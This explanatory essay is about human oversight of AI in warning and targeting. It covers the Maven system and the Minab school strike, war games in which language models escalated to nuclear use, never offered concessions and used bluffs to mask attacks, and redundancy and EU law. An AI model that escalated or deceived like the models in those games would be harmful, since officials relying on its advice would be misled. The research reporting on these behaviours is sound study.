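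The same kind of fault occurs when a river gauge stops transmitting but its last reading stays on the screen. Someone had correctly interpreted the evidence, but the people choosing targets never received the correction. More sensitive satellites would not have helped, because the existing ones had already photographed the wall.

#### What Maven did

Military planners were using the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to Military Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. The system includes Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American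 strikes in Iran.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once and can do much of the work before a war, so the average does not mean that anyone approved the school in 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process information quickly and that humans made the final decisions about what to attack.

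The military began investigating in March 2026. The Pentagon had not released its findings by mid-October, and sources told The Straits Times that senior officials intended to withhold them until at least after the November elections. What the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from people who have described it to journalists.

| Claim | Basis | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The target record was years out of date | People briefed on the inquiry, former officers and several news investigations | Well supported |
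| An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in an unconnected system | Accounts of the inquiry by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg | Credible, but not officially published |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike | Bloomberg's account of what investigators found | Reported, with little public detail about how |
| AI selected the school as a target | Suspicions, and questions from members of Congress | Not established |
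| AI would have caught the error | The argument of one early news report | Plausible but untested |

In that early report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and people familiar with the campaign said the site would have been on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades. They said AI at that time mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, human analysts failed to notice the school or failed to enter it in the database, though an internet search could have revealed it.

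The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's later account as a chain of outdated intelligence, wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. It adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Bloomberg's account is compatible with the earlier one, since people may have put the false record in the database and Maven may then have carried it into a strike plan before anyone rechecked it.

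Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which Military Times puts at roughly 60 per cent, is of little help in deciding between them. A Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the strike told the paper that it was almost certainly aimed at coordinates supplied in advance. If so, the missile would have gone to the wrong place even if Maven had recognised every object correctly.

#### What human approval could add

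Someone who approves a target using the same record as the software has no independent evidence about the building. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers would have looked at targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images if they saw an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone asked. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

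A faster campaign leaves less time to learn from mistakes, even if each target gets the same attention as before. Suppose one target record in 200 has an error that would lead to civilian deaths. A campaign that strikes 50 targets a day will act on such a record about once every four days, so commanders may learn of the first mistake in time to recheck the list. A campaign that strikes 1,000 targets on its first day will probably act on about five such records before anyone has learned from the first.

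Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Keating reports that Palantir has changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. How much this helps depends on what the software consults. Rereading the old database entry would have repeated the mistake of identifying the school as a naval facility. Comparing the entry with recent images, public maps or the analyst's note from 2019 could have revealed the error. A public map would also flag many legitimate targets near a school or clinic, and someone would need time to check each one.

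Other conflicts provide little reassurance that combining AI with human approval protects civilians. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm, and describes an increase in civilian harm when the technology was introduced. The AI did not necessarily cause that increase, because the pace and aims of the campaign may have changed at the same time.

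### Language models in war games

The chatbot in the ship case supplied a false fact, and commanders worked out the response. Researchers have also studied what language models do when they choose the response. In a war game, players act as governments in an invented crisis and choose moves from a list or describe them in words. Language models can play many games quickly and write down reasons for every move.

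*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that framed the debate, both of which used models that newer ones have since replaced. Rivera and others found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and others presented both models and national security experts with a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation, and they failed to respond meaningfully to differences between opponents.

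In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros had language models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to take advantage of each other. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when that lowered their scores sharply. In a 2026 study, Payne examined whether such differences would also appear in a simulated nuclear crisis.

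#### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers loosely modelled on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

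On each turn, the models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The options ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores Payne gave them on a scale that ended at 1,000.

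The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that side knew it was an accident. The opponent could not tell from the action alone whether it was a mistake or a deliberate attack, much like an officer facing an ambiguous alarm. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games.

The table shows how far each model escalated. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself. The counts are calculated from Payne's percentages.

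| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both through accidents |

The two accidents affect how the last column should be read. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation turned both into all-out war. Both choices were already extreme, but only Gemini deliberately chose the highest level.

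GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six sides it played and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games. An official who had tested it only on crises without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

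The forecasts are most relevant to warning. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced stronger actions than it took for 18 turns. On the next turn, Gemini cited this pattern and forecast a large conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose its expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini had treated the earlier bluffs much as people treat false alarms, so GPT-5.2's record of restraint helped conceal the attack.

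Payne gives another game as an example of the same failure. Gemini's notes included the possibility that "crying wolf" might mask a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. Payne's own account of the accidents makes this example less convincing, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which is close to what Gemini forecast, and the further escalation to all-out war was accidental.

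#### Why simulated escalation is weak evidence about advice

The models in Payne's games played leaders, whereas a language model in a ministry would more probably summarise reports or list options for officials. A model told to win a contest may produce very different text from one asked what could go wrong with a plan. Officials can also reject a proposal, ask why a concession is missing from the list, or consult an ally, none of which happened in the simulation.

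Payne's instructions probably affected the results too. They described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model that called its unpredictability a useful tool may partly have been playing its assigned role. The games also had winners and losers, decided by a knockout or by the final balance between the sides. Giving up a disputed province therefore mostly moved a player closer to losing, even though a real government might be glad to have avoided a war by doing so.

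Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. The samples were also small. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out nuclear war in the 14 sides it played, but at 95 per cent confidence its true rate in such games could be as high as 19 per cent. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but people in a simulation, unlike leaders in a real crisis, know that nobody will die. The 2024 comparison with experts avoids that problem, though it used older models.

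The results still show that a change in framing can go with a drastic change in a model's choices, which is a good reason to test any adviser on the same crisis with and without a deadline. The complete absence of concessions is also worth testing for, because an adviser that never suggests one could mislead officials even if each proposal looked reasonable.

A fairer test of advice would have real officials manage a simulated crisis, some with a model's suggestions and others without. Researchers could then measure how often the suggestions changed a decision and whether they improved it. The thesis experiment on nuclear crises came closer to this than Payne's games because people made the decisions, but most participants were not experts and the AI advice was scripted.

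### The case for machine advice

Leaders in a crisis often consider too few options. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, argues that AI could widen the range of options and so counter leaders' tendency to favour whatever information they heard most recently. This could help with methods like the Pearl Harbor model, which cannot warn of a target that nobody has listed. A language model asked for ten other places the carriers might be going could have included Oahu, and a person could have read the list in a minute.

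The Carnegie Endowment also points out that examining more options could slow a decision, though a better decision might be worth the delay. AI could also encourage groupthink if people trust it too much. An analyst may hesitate to challenge a system that everyone else believes is all-knowing, and the group then converges on the system's conclusion. As with numerical estimates, the risk is probably smaller if people write down their own explanations before they see the model's.

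Such software could also save time. Suppose an official has two hours to decide and 200 reports that would take ten hours to read, at three minutes each. A summary that takes 20 minutes to read leaves an hour and 40 minutes, enough to read the dozen reports that matter most and call someone who can confirm them. But the official could instead decide right after reading the summary, and nobody would check anything. Maven was valuable to commanders because it shortened work that had taken people much longer, but at Minab someone could have found the school with a few minutes of searching.

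Payne similarly defends simulations as a way to analyse strategy, provided researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. A staff could run a planned show of force through many simulated crises and look for ways an opponent might misread it. How often those games ended in war would mean little, but a single plausible misreading that the staff had not considered could be useful, because people can examine it on its merits without trusting the model that produced it.

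The case for language models is stronger when they suggest what people should consider or check than when they supply facts that people cannot trace to a source. A useless explanation for troop movements wastes a minute of an analyst's time, but officers may act on a model's false claim about a ship's cargo if nobody traces its source.

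## Organisational designs that join machines and people

Whether anyone traces a claim to its source depends partly on the analyst's care and partly on whether the organisation has assigned someone to do it, with enough time and data. The table compares five ways of dividing the work between machines and people.

| Design | Time needed | Error it guards against | Error it invites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
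| Software releases the warning under preset rules | Seconds | A warning that comes too late because someone hesitated or was asleep | A false alert from a fault nobody foresaw | The alert for a Nevada earthquake that never happened |
| One person must approve it | Seconds to minutes | An alarm that makes no sense to someone who knows the background | That person's own mistake, absence or deference to the machine | Hawaii's 2018 missile alert, which one officer could send alone |
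| Person and machine judge separately, then compare | Minutes to days | A person copying the machine's mistake | Both overlooking the same threat, after which nobody looks again | Forecasting tests in which a second person settled disagreements |
| Larger and more senior groups join in stages | Minutes to hours | A large response to one post's mistake | Precautions at each stage that look threatening from outside | The American missile-warning conferences |
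| A second team uses its own data | Minutes if its sensors are already running, otherwise days or more | A fault or deception in the first team's data | Each team relying on the other to be careful | A bomber crew who checked on a silent radar base in 1961 |

Only the last design is certain to bring in new evidence. A larger conference adds people and authority, but if everyone looks at the same display, an error in it can mislead them all. The American conferences worked as a check because some members received data directly from the sensors.

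Organisations can use several designs for one hazard. They can let software act alone where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, and add people and independent data as the action becomes harder to reverse.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no organisational design can prevent every serious accident. His *Accidents, Normal* summarises the theory, which he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things went wrong there, three of which had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident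 had not seen what was wrong.

Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable, though perhaps very rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he calls these accidents "normal". A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled if failures spread before anyone can step in. (Coupling here refers to the speed of failures, not to how machine output and human judgement affect each other.) His chart places military early warning among the systems with both properties.

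Fast processes need central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system. But unexpected combinations of small failures need decisions by the operators closest to them. A system that has fast processes and is also prone to such failures would have to be centralised and decentralised at once, which Perrow thinks is difficult and perhaps impossible.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others were more optimistic. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and looked for habits they shared. A blog post, Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), lists several, including leaders who put safety first, independent channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a problem, and learning from near misses. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe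 also advise managers not to explain away unusual events as familiar ones. NASA managers seem to have done this in 2003, when they treated the foam that hit the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch as another harmless debris strike.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to Perrow, Sagan applied each theory in turn to the accidents and near misses and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Group interests had made training ineffective, and units often failed to learn from accidents.

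The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, has published a list of mishaps that draws partly on Sagan's book. In August 1962, the crew of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber made a navigation error and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. Commanders decided to use a less provocative route, but the orders had not gone out by October, so bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

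Perrow has a stake in the test he reports, because it favoured his own theory. The engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and two other colleagues, is more critical of both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They point out that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked.

The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk in each past incident was low. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance of surviving them all would be 82 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it would be 36 per cent. Assuming that the risks were equal and independent, 20 incidents without a war rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 14 per cent per incident.

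Leveson and colleagues criticise both theories. Perrow's chart places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet commercial flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. They say he treats all systems in an industry as alike, although engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled each design will be. Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, similarly notes that the theory has been criticised for technological determinism.

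The high-reliability researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they can't show that the habits they found produced those records. Air traffic control is safe partly because its rules keep aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. The researchers also observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather without much loss.

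Perrow held to his view that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to him.

High-reliability habits are sensible for a warning centre, but their success on aircraft carriers is weak evidence that they would be enough. A carrier's crew practises landings often and learns within seconds whether each one went well, while missile-warning crews have never seen a nuclear attack. The organisations in the original studies also had stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. If a centre keeps replacing its software, its staff will know the previous version better than the current one.

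### Safeguards that add danger

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites, warns that an extra safeguard can backfire in three ways. It can introduce a common-cause failure. It can lead people to make less effort because they expect someone else to do the checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. It can also make people feel so well protected that they take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

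Safeguards in nuclear warning have sometimes had hidden faults. On 24 November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command lost all its links to NORAD and the missile-warning radars at once. The links were supposed to back each other up, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Officers had to consider an attack because separate links seemed so unlikely to fail together, and bomber crews started their engines. A B-52 flying near the radar base at Thule, Greenland, then radioed the base and reported that no attack had taken place.

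The bomber provided evidence that did not depend on the failed links. But in January 1968, another B-52 near Thule caught fire and crashed on the ice seven miles from the base. It was carrying nuclear weapons and had been secretly monitoring the radar site, according to the National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"*. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that if they had caused one, the base's radio, its bomb alarm and the bomber's own radio link would all have given signs of an attack. A flight meant to guard against false alarms could therefore have caused an extremely convincing one. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States ended its airborne alert the day after the crash.

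Adding alarms can also add false alarms. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and activated the sabotage alarm, which automatically set off alarms at other bases. Because of faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm there sounded as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The aircraft were starting down the runway when someone drove out from the command centre and signalled them to stop.

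People may also rely on checks that nobody has made. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* argues that each added precaution encourages false confidence. In its example, from August 2007, US airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under a bomber's wing. The bomber carried them from North Dakota to Louisiana, although several crews should have noticed the warheads before takeoff.

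The examples show that these effects occur, but not how strong they usually are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, says no public data exist on their strength. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried lowering it by 15 per cent, or 5 per cent, of its current value with each additional guard. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force under these assumptions, calculated as the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

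| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each takes off 15 per cent | Each takes off 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards are best and six are useless under Sagan's assumption, but every added guard helps under the mildest assumption. The same uncertainty applies to officers who check an alarm, so a centre would have to test its own staff to learn whether a third check is worthwhile. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation also depends on its assumptions.

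Leveson and colleagues argue that duplicate parts protect well against random breakdowns in loosely coupled systems but do little against a mistake in the design. Removing the hazard is usually cheaper and more effective. After 1980, NORAD removed one such hazard by changing its line checks so that they no longer resembled attack warnings.

An earlier step is to leave out risky components. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that no false alarm in nuclear command systems has led to a loss largely because of conservative practice. In the Nautilus Institute edition of the same report, she argues that AI has no place in these systems because engineers cannot assure its safety. Excluding AI would avoid new faults but also give up any improvement it could make in recognising false alarms.

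### Working rules for a human check

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control, according to the National Security Archive. People are a safeguard only if their working conditions let them find a mistake and act on it. Evidence supports some of the rules meant to create those conditions, while others rest on expert advice and a few well-known cases.

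Access to raw data has the strongest support. In the laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them, and officers used direct sensor data to show that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. There is less evidence on how best to present the data. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) advise showing each reading alongside past values, expected values and related information. For example, a marathon runner's low resting heart rate may keep setting off a hospital alarm until someone compares it with what is normal for that patient. They based this advice on 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, and did not test whether such displays improve decisions.

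Some indirect evidence supports drills with planted errors. People who practised with frequent signals later did better at watching for rare ones, and people who had seen an AI adviser fail were less likely to follow its next mistake. Bunn reports that mock attacks on nuclear sites have been very valuable for finding weaknesses, although the guards know when a test is happening. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* advises testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

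Airport X-ray software already tests screeners during ordinary work by planting images of weapons in pictures of real bags. In the base-rate example, 8.7 per cent of alarms were true. If a centre added 100 planted events to those 100,000 cases, about 16 per cent of alarms would come from a real or planted event, and operators would have more reason to check each one. Supervisors could also count how many planted events the staff missed. A missile-warning centre should run such tests on a separate system, because a planted attack on a live display could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979.

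The evidence on staffing is mixed. Experiments show that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, which supports short shifts and regular breaks. Adding people quickly may not help. Bunn found some evidence, from interviews with guards at some American nuclear plants, that rapid expansion after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had brought longer hours, weaker background checks and less training. But a larger force can require two people for critical tasks, which a very small one may be unable to do.

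Continuous human checking is expensive because filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If staff work 40 hours a week and are away a fifth of the time for holidays, illness and training, one post needs more than five people, and a two-person check needs more than ten. A centre that plans for two people on duty but employs six will probably have only one on duty on many nights.

The case for reserving time for doubt rests mainly on expert advice. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", in which a nuclear command system would automatically slow down when it received unusual inputs. They give no evidence that it works. The delay would help only if someone used it to consult another source, and an enemy might send strange signals to trigger it. Delaying only the irreversible decision would limit that danger, because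 crews could still take shelter or move aircraft.

The evidence on authority to downgrade an alarm also consists of advice and individual cases. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because stopping a landing there can only make the situation safer, since the aircraft flies around and tries again. But at a busy airport, stopping a landing can put the aircraft in another's path.

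Downgrading a missile alarm is more like the airport case, since it reduces the risk of a mistaken launch but raises the risk of being unprepared for a real attack. One compromise would be to let a junior officer lower the reported confidence in a warning without permission, but require a second person to agree before anyone cancels protective measures.

People are unlikely to use that authority if they expect to be punished for it. An officer who could lose their career for dismissing one true alarm, but risks nothing by passing on false ones, has a strong reason to pass on every alarm. Stanislav Petrov said that after the 1983 alarm his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly. Managers can also prevent warnings by requiring too much approval, as critics say happened when Canada's epidemic-monitoring network stopped sending alerts in 2019.

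High-reliability researchers routinely recommend logging false alarms and near misses, but no controlled comparison shows how many accidents this prevents. Someone must also be responsible for acting on the logs. Otherwise a known danger may persist, as it did in 1962, when the bomber route stayed in use after commanders had recognised the danger. A useful log records what the operator saw, what they decided and what later proved true, including when they correctly rejected an alarm.

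Only expert advice and common sense support the practice of labelling AI-assisted reports. A label might have led someone to check the claim about the Chinese ship's cargo sooner. But if nearly every report carries the words "AI-assisted", readers will learn to ignore them. A better label would identify which claims came from the software, which sources it used, and whether a person had checked the claims against those sources. Researchers could test this by planting false claims in reports and counting how many of those claims readers find with each kind of label.

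### From warning to response

Even a well-checked warning is useless if nobody who receives it has both the authority and the means to act. During the 2025 Texas floods, the National Weather Service could issue a warning but could not order an evacuation, and the county officials responsible for the response were asleep or away. A written agreement can specify who decides, who their deputy is, and what happens if neither answers. This fallback matters most at night, because without it people usually do nothing.

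Officials can also agree on a trigger before a danger appears. In forecast-based humanitarian funding, an aid agency and a donor choose a forecast level, an action and a sum of money. If the forecast reaches that level, the money goes out without further meetings. This moves much of the human judgement to an earlier stage, when people have time to argue about which data to use and how many false alarms to accept.

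The World Food Programme used such a trigger in Bangladesh in July 2020. One forecast of severe flooding on the Jamuna River started preparations, and a second, closer to the flood, released the money. More than 23,000 households received about 53 dollars each by mobile phone. A 2021 evaluation by Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing because of administrative constraints. Recipient households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they also reported eating better and having lost fewer assets.

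This is good evidence that the payments helped, but weaker evidence for acting early, because the comparison households did not get the same money after the flood. However, the evaluation found that even small differences in when households received the money affected the outcome. Cash also suits a preset trigger because a false alarm wastes little of it. If no flood comes, a poor family still has the 53 dollars, whereas an unnecessary evacuation may cost people several days' wages.

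A preset trigger can fail to release money when people need it. During Malawi's drought in 2016, a regional insurance scheme at first paid nothing because its model was based on a slower-growing kind of maize than many farmers had planted. The insurer paid about 8 million dollars after local evidence revealed the mistake. A scheme that also lets people release money on other evidence should name those people in advance and require them to publish their reasons, to limit political pressure.

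### Who answers for a mistake

When a warning system fails, inquiries often begin with the last person who operated it. Perrow says operators are generally the first to be blamed, partly because the organisation can then retrain or replace a few people instead of redesigning the system. At Three Mile Island, the operators were blamed for reducing the emergency cooling water, although they had been trained to do so.

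The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they hardly control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An officer with 15 seconds to approve an alert, and no data except the software's conclusion, may mainly protect the people who designed the arrangement from blame.

Operators who ignore clear evidence or skip a check they had time to make should still answer for it. But responsibility should depend on which decisions each person controlled, so the official who set the threshold should answer for that choice, and the manager who left one person on the night shift should answer for the staffing.

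Inquiries can also misjudge causes if they examine only failures. Perrow points out that investigators who find two unusual conditions after an accident tend to blame them without checking places that had the same conditions but no accident. Suppose an officer was tired and used a confusing menu on the night of a false alert. If officers had worked under the same conditions on 400 other nights without a false alert, something else probably contributed. Logs of ordinary shifts would let investigators make that comparison.

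#### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

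An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery or medical devices.

Article 14 covers several of the working rules described above, particularly training and the authority to say no. It doesn't set a minimum time for a check or require a second source of data. An overseer could therefore have the power to override the system but no independent data for judging whether it is wrong.

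The Act also covers only part of early warning. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that sorts emergency calls, and safety components used to manage road traffic or supply water, gas and electricity. The list does not name flood, earthquake or epidemic forecasting, so whether Article 14 applies to such a system depends on how it is used.

Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the oversight duty does not apply to missile warning or to software that prepares targets for an army. American law has a narrower statement on nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. The principle covers what happens after the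 president decides, not how officers check the warning that leads to the decision.
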